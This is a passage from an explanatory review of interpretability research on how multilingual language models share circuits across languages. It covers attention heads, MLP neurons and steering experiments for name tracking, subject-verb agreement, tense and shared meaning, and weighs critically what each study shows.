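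It's also debatable how much this circuit has to do with grammar. The algorithm depends only on which name occurs once, not on the verb or on what an indirect object is. Wang and colleagues exploited this by inserting a sentence that repeated the right name too, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. The Chinese sentences have a different word order from the English ones, since the gift comes before the verb and the prompt ends with "gave" instead of "to", but they also repeat only one of the two names. The BLOOM result is therefore good evidence that the model handles repeated names the same way in both languages, and weaker evidence that it has a common representation of who gives and who receives.

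A head that matters in two languages may respond to different information in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined this with 800 gift sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. For each head in a circuit, their method finds the directions in the residual stream, which they call signals, that make the head attend to a particular token, and the earlier components that wrote them. In both models they tested, mGPT and Gemma 2 2B, most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but the signals the heads received often depended on the language.

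Franco and colleagues then grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were in both components and signals. In mGPT, the prompts separated by whether the giver or the receiver was named first, and then by language. Swapping the two names changed the circuit more than translating the whole sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompts separated by language and not by the order of the names. More closely related languages had more similar circuits in both models, but with four languages there are only six pairs to compare.

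### Two models with no training data in common

BLOOM learned English and Chinese together, which might be why it has one circuit for both. To find out whether joint training is necessary, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a smaller model trained to imitate the original Chinese one. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters but learned from entirely different text. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.5% of its English prompts, and CPM did so in 84.5% of its Chinese ones. The right name was the top prediction in 97.5% of cases for GPT-2 and 57.5% for CPM.

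Path patching found these heads in each model, written as layer.head. The S-inhibition heads for GPT-2 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | Distilled CPM (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
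| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | none found |
| Copy suppression head | none listed | 11.2 |

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 5.5 appears in both columns by coincidence. The models share the same set of roles, in the same order from early to late layers. Zhang and colleagues also tested some of the roles by ablation. When they disabled head 7.0, CPM's only S-inhibition head, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the right one, as the algorithm predicts.

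The two models seem to differ in the last two rows. GPT-2's negative name movers use information from the S-inhibition heads to lower the scores of names they attend to. CPM's head 11.2 instead takes information directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues describe this head as a copy suppression head and suggest that the contrast could help researchers study how circuits emerge in training.

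However, the contrast is smaller than it seems from the labels. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small are copy suppression heads. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, such a head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts the prediction "love". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on ordinary text. In the gift sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the score of "Mary" even though it is the right answer.

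The models still differ in that CPM's head lowers the score of the wrong name, while GPT-2 small's heads lower the score of the right one. Language is probably not the reason, because GPT-2 medium, also an English model, is more like the Chinese model CPM in this respect than like GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, much as CPM's head does. This head contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

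GPT-2 and CPM converged on this algorithm, so a model doesn't need bilingual training to learn it. Learning to predict text in which names recur may be enough, at least for this architecture. But convergence doesn't explain why BLOOM uses mostly the same heads for both languages, since it could have learned two copies of the algorithm in different heads. BLOOM must have saved capacity in some way that two separate models cannot.

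One model per language is little evidence for a general rule, and CPM often ranks some other word above the right name. The search also followed the steps of Wang and colleagues and looked for the types of attention head they had found, so it was better suited to confirming the known outline than to finding an unfamiliar mechanism. In January 2026, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* still described shared structures in independently trained models as underexplored.

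### Subject number in English and Spanish

Subject-verb agreement is more clearly a matter of grammar. In "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", the verb form depends on "executive", although "manager" is closer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà built Spanish pairs in the same style. They used GPT-4 to generate nouns and verbs and kept only those that Gemma represents as single tokens.

Activation patching gave nearly the same results for Gemma 2B in English and Spanish. In both languages, attention head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) moves the subject's number to the last token, L17H4 also supports the right verb, and L17H7 works against it. L13H7 spreads its attention over much of the sentence rather than attending mainly to the subject noun. In the English sentences, the middle layers have already copied the subject's number to later words such as "that" and "embarrassed", so the head can pick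 it up there.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how L13H7 represents grammatical number by applying principal component analysis to its outputs at the last token. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Position along that direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects in both languages.

Several MLPs after the head use this signal. In English, the MLP in layer 13 contributes the most, and nearly all of its contribution comes from neuron 2069. A neuron in Gemma's type of MLP can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, so it can push the output either way. When neuron 2069 is positive, it raises the scores of plural verbs such as "are" and "were" and lowers those of singular ones, and when it is negative, it favours "is", "has" and "was". It has the same effect on the Spanish verbs in the dataset, which are forms of "to be" and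 "to have". However, negative values also promote a few rarer plural verbs from other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano" ("they seem").

Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked the link between the head and the neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. This measures how much the head raises or lowers the neuron's input. The dot product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones.

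The two languages' circuits match less closely in the later layers. The MLP in layer 17 contributes much more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, 1138, activates only when the subject is plural, and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French (for example, "ont", "they have"). It too responds to the output of L13H7. So English and Spanish share the number signal, but not every component that turns it into a verb.

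### Changing Spanish verbs with an English direction

If the signal really is the same in both languages, a direction found in English should control verbs in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this with a steering experiment. They first took the outputs of L13H7 on English sentences and calculated the main direction of variation, d, as a vector of length 1. They then gave Gemma 2B a Spanish sentence and, at the last token, changed the head's output from h to

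h′ = h ± αd

where α is a number that sets the strength of the push. They chose α on a separate set of validation examples. The rest of the model then ran as usual on the altered output, and they measured the logit difference between the singular and the plural Spanish verb.

When the subject was singular, adding the English direction switched the model's average preference to the plural verb. When the subject was plural, subtracting the direction switched it to the singular verb. In one example with a singular subject, the ten most likely next words originally included "era", "es" and "fue", which are singular forms of "to be". After steering, they included the plural forms "son" and "eran" instead. Common words such as "de" and "en" stayed near the top, and the output remained Spanish.

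The steering experiment is stronger evidence than overlap. Patching had shown that L13H7 matters in English and in Spanish, but the head could have encoded Spanish number along a different direction, which affected different neurons. Overlap would then have been just as high, but the English direction would have had little effect on Spanish verbs. Because steering worked, we know that the later layers respond to the English signal during a Spanish sentence as they do to the Spanish one. In the gift sentences, by contrast, Franco and colleagues found that common heads often received signals that depended on the language.

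*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to learn features that are geometrically more similar across languages. Greater similarity did not guarantee that one language's features could replace another's.

For their steering experiment, Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report the effect of adding a random direction of the same length, which would show whether any change of that size disturbs the choice of verb. General damage is an unlikely explanation, though, because a damaged model should lose its preference for the right verb, not acquire an equally clear preference for the wrong one. Damage also should not shift the preference in opposite ways depending on the sign of the added direction.

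A more important limit is that the intervention begins at the output of L13H7, so it tests what the model does with the number signal but not how it works out that a Spanish subject is plural. The earlier layers could do that separately for each language. Spanish and English are also fairly close relatives that usually mark plural nouns with "-s", and Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that the result may not extend to more distant languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which covers 29 languages, reports that sharing is partial and uneven.

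### Agreement in other models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar arrangement in two more Gemma models. Head L22H6 carries grammatical number in Gemma 7B, and head L19H3 does so in Gemma 2 2B. In both models, the main direction of the head's output again separates singular from plural in English and Spanish.

They report steering only for Gemma 2 2B, where it worked less well. With plural subjects, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish preference. With singular subjects, it weakened the preference for the right verb but did not reverse it on average. Other heads may carry more of the number signal in this model, or the Spanish sentences may need stronger steering, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. For Gemma 7B, the evidence that the two languages share a signal comes from patching and the geometry of the head's output, without a causal test of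 the direction.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found much the same mechanism outside the Gemma family. They studied English subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". A circuit of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons accounts for most of the behaviour. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they strengthen the number signal before the head moves it. The other eight act at the last token and affect the choice of verb.

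Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's verb. A single direction in the head's output had about the same effect as the whole head, and the other 255 dimensions had almost none. This model therefore has a single direction for number, as Gemma does, and the distinctive finding in Gemma 2B is that English and Spanish use the same one.

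Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of training, and its accuracy changed little afterwards, but the circuit kept changing. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the number signal. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. They saw similar changes in ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m. In every model they examined, the three most important heads at the end of training were not the same three as at step 2,000.

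The heads that carry grammatical number can therefore change even when the model's behaviour does not. A model that uses the same head for English and Spanish at the end of training may not have done so throughout. It could have begun using one language's head for the other, or switched both languages to the shared head at the same time. Yao and colleagues tested only English, so their results cannot show which happened.

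## Grammar that only some languages mark

English and Spanish verbs both change to agree with their subject, and a model can use some of the same components for both. But often one language marks a distinction that another does not. For example, English verbs change in the past tense while Chinese verbs do not, and Swedish verbs have the same present-tense form for every subject. Such cases can help show whether a model shares components between languages because both require the same grammatical operation or because the languages are similar in general.

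### The past tense in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues ran their past-tense comparison in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct with two templates, each in English and Chinese. One is "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the other reverses the tenses, so the correct next word after "Yesterday I walked. Now I also" is "walk". They took regular English verbs from an existing test collection, translated them, asked native speakers to check the translations, and kept the 62 verbs that are single tokens in both languages.

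The researchers switched to Qwen because BLOOM, the model they had used for the gift sentences, ranked the right Chinese verb first only 12.9% of the time. On the first template, Qwen's top prediction was right for 58.1% of the English verbs and 25.8% of the Chinese ones. In English, Qwen also ranked the past-tense form above the present-tense form 96.8% of the time, a comparison that isn't possible in Chinese because its verbs don't change form for tense.

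Information flow routes showed that many heads in the early layers were active in both languages. In layers 19 and 20, however, several heads were active in English and almost none in Chinese. Path patching, which was possible only in English, identified two of these layers' heads, 19.4 and 19.5. Head 19.4 was often active on English prompts but rarely on Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues projected both heads' outputs onto the vocabulary to see which words they promote. These included "was", "were" and past-tense verbs in general, even verbs unrelated to the sentence, as well as Chinese verbs with the particle "le", which marks a completed action.

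These past-tense heads promote a tense but not a particular verb, so "walk" must come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each head's output promoted the verbs in the test. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 stood out in both languages. The researchers call them copy heads, although they promote the verb in its various forms, along with similarly spelled words, synonyms and even antonyms.

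The last components they examined were the feed-forward parts (MLPs) of the final four layers, because earlier research had found that late MLPs help turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one. They then disabled each group of components by setting its output to zero. In the table, "places" are average changes in a verb's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary.

| Disabled components | English | Chinese |
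|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | Correct verb hardly moves; its present-tense form rises 83 places | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | Past-tense form falls 142 places; present-tense form falls 221 | Verb falls 202 places |
| MLPs in the last four layers | Correct verb is the top prediction 17.74% of the time, down from 58.06% | 24.19%, down from 25.08% |

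Without the late MLPs, English accuracy also fell from 97.44% to 47.44%. Accuracy here means ranking "walked" above "walk", so the model went from ranking the past tense higher in nearly all cases to doing so in about half. In one example, "visited" no longer ranked first, and "visit", "visits" and two Chinese verbs meaning "visit" moved up, which are the kinds of words the copy heads promote. It seems that in English the copy heads supply the verb and the late MLPs put it into the past tense, while in Chinese the copy heads are enough.

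The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of verbs. In English, the correct top predictions fell from 36 of the 62 verbs to 11. In Chinese, they fell by only one verb, from 16 (the 25.81% that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for the intact model) to 15 (24.19%). The table instead gives 25.08% for the intact model, which is probably a misprint because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of verbs. The English accuracy figures don't fit 62 verbs either. They would fit 78, so they may come from a slightly different set, but a fall of 50 percentage points is too large for that difference to matter.

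### Is it the same task?

The model still completed the Chinese sentences about as well with the MLPs in four layers disabled, which suggests that disabling them didn't break the model in general. But the model was already wrong on 46 of the 62 Chinese verbs, and the share of correct top predictions can't show whether it got worse on those. The logit of the correct verb would have been a more sensitive measure.

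The past-tense heads also seem less important than Zhang and colleagues suggest in calling them crucial in English. Disabling both heads barely changed the correct verb's rank, while the present-tense form rose, so the heads seem to suppress "walk" more than they promote "walked". This is consistent with the use of path patching to find them. Path patching on a past-tense and a present-tense prompt identifies components that separate the two verb forms, and a head can do this by lowering one form or raising the other.

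A more basic problem is that both English templates in the experiment require a change of form, while the Chinese prompts require only repetition. A control could use an English prompt that also requires only repetition, such as "Now I walk. Today I also". If disabling the late MLPs did no harm there, the contrast in the table would come from the operation and not from the language.

The experiment is still good evidence that a model can combine components it uses for both languages with others that matter for only one, but it can't show what determines the mix. English and Chinese differ in script, vocabulary and word structure as well as in tense, so any of these could explain why Qwen treats them differently. Telling these explanations apart would mean testing more languages, preferably including one that requires the operation in some sentences but not others.

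### Person and number in 29 languages

English marks the subject on present-tense verbs, which take an ending with "he" or "she" but not with "I", "you" or "they". In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026), Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues compared English with 24 languages that change the verb to match the subject's person or number and four that do not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish). They used six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Most have 7 to 9 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the Qwen model in the past-tense experiment.

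The English prompt was "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", which the model should continue with "speaks". The other languages used translations of this prompt. The two prompts in each minimal pair differed only in the pronoun, for example "I" and "he" or "he" and "they". English verbs change form in two of the four contrasts.

For languages that inflect the verb, Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish "meter" (to put) qualifies in the models that split "meto" into "met" and "o" and "metes" into "met" and "es". They excluded "conocer" (to know) because its forms differ before the last token. They also dropped every prompt the model got wrong. They then patched each attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, using 50 prompts for each contrast, and scored the effect in two ways.

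Target-logit recovery is the average increase in the logit of the correct form:

target-logit recovery = average of (L patched − L corrupted)

Here L is the logit of the form that is correct in the clean prompt. Minimal-pair recovery also takes the competing form into account. It is the share restored in ordinary activation patching, calculated from averages over the prompts:

minimal-pair recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

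Δ is the logit of the clean prompt's form minus that of the corrupted prompt's form.

Suppose the clean prompt has "tú" (you), which calls for the ending "es", and the corrupted prompt has "yo" (I), which calls for "o". Say Δ is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises the logit of "es" by 2 and leaves "o" alone has a target-logit recovery of 2 and a minimal-pair recovery of 2/8, or 25%. A patch that raises both logits by 2 has the same target-logit recovery, but its minimal-pair recovery is 0 because the difference between the logits doesn't change.

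To compare two languages, Gidi and colleagues took the absolute value of every head's score in each language and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. They did this separately for each model, contrast and patching direction, so they never matched heads across models.

Among the inflecting languages, the correlation for minimal-pair recovery averaged 0.588. It ranged from 0.504 for one contrast between "we" and "they" to 0.689 for one between "I" and "you". Correlations varied widely across language pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.32. High values occurred between close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese and also between less closely related languages, although 20 of the 24 languages are Indo-European. Correlations for target-logit recovery were lower and more variable.

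A correlation of 0.588 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the heads would be for an unrelated task. In BLOOM, two unrelated English tasks reached 0.48, though with a different measure of head activity. The correlation also ignores signs, so a head counts as a match even if it supports the right ending in one language and opposes it in another.

The comparison with the other languages had to use target-logit recovery, because minimal-pair recovery needs two different verb forms. In every model family, inflecting languages were on average more similar to each other than to non-inflecting languages. The four non-inflecting languages didn't resemble one another much either. In all six models, the head scores for English were closer to those of the inflecting languages when the contrast involved the third person singular, where English verbs change form. This difference was largest in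 Gemma and BLOOM, and smaller in Mistral and Llama 2.

Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuits when languages require the same operation, and that the operation matters more than the language. The English result is their best evidence because only the need for an ending changes, so English's vocabulary, script and share of the training data can't explain the shift.

As a smaller BLOOM model was trained, similarity between languages tended to increase, so the languages seem to have converged on similar heads, at least in BLOOM. This bears on a question left open by the work on Pythia, in which the heads for English agreement kept changing after the model had learned the task. Further training BLOOM to follow instructions made no consistent difference.

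### What the heads attend to

A head that scores highly in two languages may still do a different job in each. To check, Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads in each condition attend when the model is about to produce the verb's last token.

| Heads | Attention to pronoun | Attention to infinitive | Attention to other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting languages, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
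| Inflecting languages, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-inflecting languages, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

(The figures for the infinitive are what remains after subtracting the other two from 1.)

The heads attend more to the pronoun in inflecting languages, where it determines the ending. They attend more to the infinitive in the other languages, though their attention to it is still low. This would make sense if the model relied more on copying the verb in those languages, as Qwen did in Chinese.

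When the same head was among the top 20 in two languages, its attention patterns in the two were very similar, with an average similarity of about 0.93 under either recovery measure. But the comparison uses only three numbers to describe each head, and the last is usually the largest. On cosine similarity, a standard way to compare such lists, the average profiles of the inflecting and non-inflecting languages in the table would score 0.98 against each other. So 0.93 is weak evidence that a head has the same role in both languages, and comparing different heads would have provided a useful baseline.

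Attention figures also can't show whether a head responds to the same signal in both languages. Franco and colleagues found that heads often did not in the gift sentences.

### Too little to measure

Target-logit recovery is less reliable in languages that do not inflect verbs for person. The Swedish for "speak" is "talar" after both "jag" (I) and "han" (he), so the clean and corrupted prompts have the same correct answer. If the model gives "talar" a logit of 12.0 after one pronoun and 12.1 after the other, patching can restore only 0.1, and such a small difference could have many causes unrelated to grammar.

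If the scores for Swedish are mostly noise, they will correlate poorly with those for Spanish even if the model uses the same heads for both. They will also correlate poorly with those for Danish, and Gidi and colleagues did find low correlations among the non-inflecting languages. They interpret this as a sign that the measure isn't just picking up a general prediction pattern, but one would equally expect low correlations if the measure had nothing consistent to detect.

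The same objection applies to the English shift. English uses the same verb form with "I" and "you", which leaves the patch little to recover, but different forms with "I" and "he", where the patch can have a clear effect. English could therefore come to resemble Spanish only because its scores become less noisy. The attention figures don't rule this out. On a noisy measure, the top 20 heads would include many that have nothing to do with the subject, and these would attend less to the pronoun.

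Researchers could check this by splitting each language's prompts into halves and correlating the two sets of head scores. If the Swedish halves agreed with each other but not with Spanish, the difference between the languages would be real. If the Swedish halves didn't agree with each other, the comparison would be uninformative. The study doesn't report these correlations within each language. This problem affects only the comparison across groups, because minimal-pair recovery has a clear signal in the inflecting languages and the similarity among them doesn't depend on Swedish or Chinese.

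Another limitation is that prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense" are grammar exercises, with the pronoun right next to the verb. A model might answer them using what it learned from verb tables in textbooks. In ordinary sentences, it may first have to identify which noun is the subject, as in the "executive" sentences from the English-Spanish study.

Gidi and colleagues also patched only attention heads. They acknowledge that this leaves out how the MLPs use the subject's number after a head delivers it. In the past-tense experiment, disabling the late MLPs had very different effects in English and Chinese. A study of heads alone could therefore find that two languages are very similar while missing the components where they differ most.

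### Do related languages share more?

Other studies suggest that sharing depends on how similar the languages are. Most of them count individual entries of the residual stream, which are much smaller units than attention heads. Each entry is one number in the vector at a token position.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied agreement in English and several other European languages. In sentences such as "The doctor near the cars observes it", they patched in one neuron's activation at a time from "The doctors near the cars" and measured how far the model shifted towards "observe". They then compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each sentence type.

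In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next token, the overlap between languages was well above chance, but most of the important entries mattered in only one language. In multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words, languages rarely shared important entries. The overlap was highest between English and French, although German and Dutch are closer relatives of English. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because English and French have many words in common and a similar word order. There are too few language pairs to establish a trend, but the result indicates that similarities other than ancestry might matter.

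In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, including tense, person and number. They trained classifiers to read each category from the last layer of three models and identified the 50 most informative entries in that layer for each language. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these entries, compared with the 6.5% expected by chance in the two smaller models. Depending on the model, the overlap was significant in 40% to 74% of language pairs for number, but in only 8% to 23% for tense.

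Languages from the same branch of a family, such as the Baltic languages, tended to share more entries. But overlap also correlated very strongly with the amount of training data, so two well-resourced languages could have a high overlap even if they weren't closely related. The method is also purely correlational, since a classifier can extract information from entries that the model doesn't use.

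The largest comparison is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Gemma-3-4B pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most differently to the two. For agreement, English and Russian shared 9.99% of these entries on average, and English and Chinese shared 2.22%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Two halves of the sentences from a single language shared between 66% and 83%, so the selection was fairly consistent within each language.

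The difference between Russian and Chinese could be due to how similar each language is to English, but it could just as well be due to the grammatical task. The Russian sentences test whether verbs agree with their subjects, as many of the English ones do. Chinese has no such agreement. Its sentences test whether a pronoun fits the noun it refers to, and whether a noun has the right classifier, a word placed between a number and a noun. English has no equivalent system of classifiers. The comparison therefore changes both the language and the grammatical task, as the past-tense experiment did.

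Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoid this problem in a second analysis, which covers only subject-verb agreement in number. Across 1,586 pairs of languages, drawn from 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax had more entries in common. In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 71.84% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. All these languages require the verb to agree with its subject, so a shared operation does not guarantee a high overlap.

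The analysis measures similarity between languages using databases of their syntactic features, so two unrelated languages can score as similar if they build sentences in the same way. This measure may partly reflect how many grammatical operations two languages share, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Czech and Serbo-Croatian also have similar vocabularies, and Breton probably has far less training data than either. The analysis doesn't separate these influences from syntax.

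The entries that respond to an ungrammatical sentence may not be the ones that determine which verb the model produces. In Gemma, disabling the entries for an English construction lowered accuracy on that construction by about 21 percentage points on average, so they affect the model's judgements. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't test whether disabling the entries found in one language impairs agreement in another.

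### The effect of a first language

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), Issam, Semerci and colleagues trained small bilingual models from scratch, each on English and one of 15 other languages. Some models trained on both languages from the start. Others trained on only the first language for a quarter, half or three quarters of the training, then on both. The researchers filtered out text that mixed languages because it would have given some models extra clues about how the two correspond.

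They then identified the units that respond to English grammar in each model and compared them across models, checking, for example, whether a model that had first learned German used the same units for English as one that had first learned French. They tested only English grammar, so differences between operations could not affect the result. Units in separately trained models don't naturally correspond to one another, so the researchers also measured the overlap in untrained models and corrected for it.

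When models learned English and another language together from the start, the overlap in the units they used for English was unrelated to the syntactic distance between their other languages. When English came later, models whose first languages were more alike shared more of these units, with a correlation between distance and overlap of about −0.23 to −0.26. The correlation reached −0.37 when English came last and each English sentence followed its translation in the first language. There was no significant correlation for models trained only on English.

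These correlations are weak, but they suggest that similarity can influence how a model organises grammar even when the operation stays the same, and that the order of training matters. Multilingual models usually learn from a mixture of languages throughout, which is closer to the condition in which Issam and colleagues found no relationship. Their result therefore doesn't explain the pattern in Gemma. It also concerns the units for English in different models, not the units that two languages share in one model.

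### Shared routing, different words

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different parts of the computation. A model has to find the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and choose a word. The first two steps can work similarly in any language with agreement, but the last depends on the language's endings. The circuit for English and Spanish agreement roughly follows this pattern. One head carries number in both languages, and some later MLPs contribute more in one language than in the other.

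The location of the units fits this account. In the English tests by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers, and more of them were in MLPs than in attention. These layers are close to the point where the model chooses a word, so one would expect languages to differ more there. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a similar division in models trained on different mixtures of languages. Its attribution graphs contain many multilingual features in the middle layers, while the early and late layers are more specific to one language. The circuits for determiners, words such as "the" and "a", remained largely language-specific.

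Some of the disagreement must also come from the size of the units being compared, as it did when researchers compared different English tasks. The same model could have both a correlation of 0.588 between head scores and an overlap of 9.99% between sets of entries.

A model seems to share some computation between languages when they require the same operation, and the similarity of the languages affects how much of the detailed computation it shares. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks because so much of it depends on target-logit recovery. The 57-language analysis supports the second claim more directly, although it can't show whether syntax, vocabulary or training data is responsible.

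Some of the languages in the August 2026 study could separate the explanations better. Verbs change with the subject in Icelandic but not in its close relatives Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. The heads for Icelandic should be more like those for Finnish or Turkish than those for Norwegian if the operation matters most, and the reverse if relatedness does. The test would need a measure that gives consistent scores in Norwegian, where the verb form stays the same.

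## Shared meaning and the choice of output language

Many researchers think that multilingual models share their processing of meaning across languages, much as Gemma 2B shares its signal for subject number between English and Spanish. On this view, the early layers turn words into representations of meaning, the middle layers process these in much the same way for every language, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If this is right, a researcher should be able to change the meaning of a model's output without changing its language, and vice versa.

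### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to begin the answer. They trained a sparse network with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs, and used it to draw an attribution graph for each prompt.

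The three graphs have the same outline. Features for smallness are active at the word "small", "petit" or "小", and features for antonyms are active at the last token. Together they activate features for largeness. Other features track the prompt's language, partly by responding to the quotation mark, and determine which word for "large" the model outputs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore divide the computation into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and a language.

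To test this division, they suppressed the features for one part at a time and activated replacements.

| Part | Location of its features | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
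| Language | First few layers, last token | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, just as the English number direction had worked on Spanish verbs. The synonym features needed an unnatural strength, six times their normal activation, which might mean that they fit the circuits poorly. Any poor fit has little to do with moving between languages, because the answer began to change at about four times the normal activation in all three languages, including English.

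The graphs miss an important step. The antonym features seem to promote "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. It can therefore show that the antonym features are needed, but not how the model gets from "small" to "large". The example is also favourable, since Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

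### Shared features and shared circuits

A feature can be active in two languages without affecting the answer in both. The antonym graphs contain 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to stay in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker features. A feature must be active to appear in a graph, so the other half of the 20 fell below the influence cutoff in at least one language, though some may have missed it only narrowly. Counting active features therefore makes the three circuits look more alike than they are.

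The same caution applies to a broader measurement in the study. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that activated anywhere in each version. For each layer, they compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the middle layers were much more likely to be shared between translations than those at the beginning and end. Haiku also shared more features than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two Latin-alphabet languages. Anthropic reports that Haiku's overall sharing was more than double the smaller model's.

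Jermyn and Gurnee later found in *Features & In-context learning* that this overlap rises with the length of the text. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations dominate the score, for example when a feature fires weakly because the sparse network is imperfect. A longer paragraph gives every feature more chances to fire, and a feature counts if it fires even once. The size of the overlap therefore means little by itself, although comparisons between layers on the same paragraphs are less affected.

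### Patching the concept or the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, separated meaning from language without using features. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and gave it pairs of translation prompts, a source and a target. Each prompt contained five example word translations, followed by a word to translate. The source prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt, after one chosen layer, into the same place in the target run.

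Patching at layers 0 to 11 didn't change the model's answer, which was "lemon" in Chinese. Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed the answer to "lemon" in Italian, and patching at later layers changed it to "book" in Italian, as the source prompt required. The last token's residual stream therefore specifies the output language by about layer 12, but doesn't contain the concept until about layer 16.

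This gap was less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more. The order may also depend on the task, since other researchers found the reverse when models recalled facts.

To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues patched the token of the word being translated, from a chosen layer through the last layer. The model then answered "book" in Chinese if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, the last token had already encoded "lemon".

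Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent the concept of a book independently of language and then express it in Chinese. Or it might have a separate representation for the German word and a separate way of translating from German into Chinese. To find out which, the researchers averaged the internal states from five prompts with the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state hᵢ is the sum of a common concept c and a language part lᵢ, then

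(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₅) / 5 = c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + l₅) / 5

If the five representations share a common part that encodes the concept, averaging them keeps the whole concept and blurs only the language. If they don't, the average mixes five different representations, and the model should struggle to translate it.

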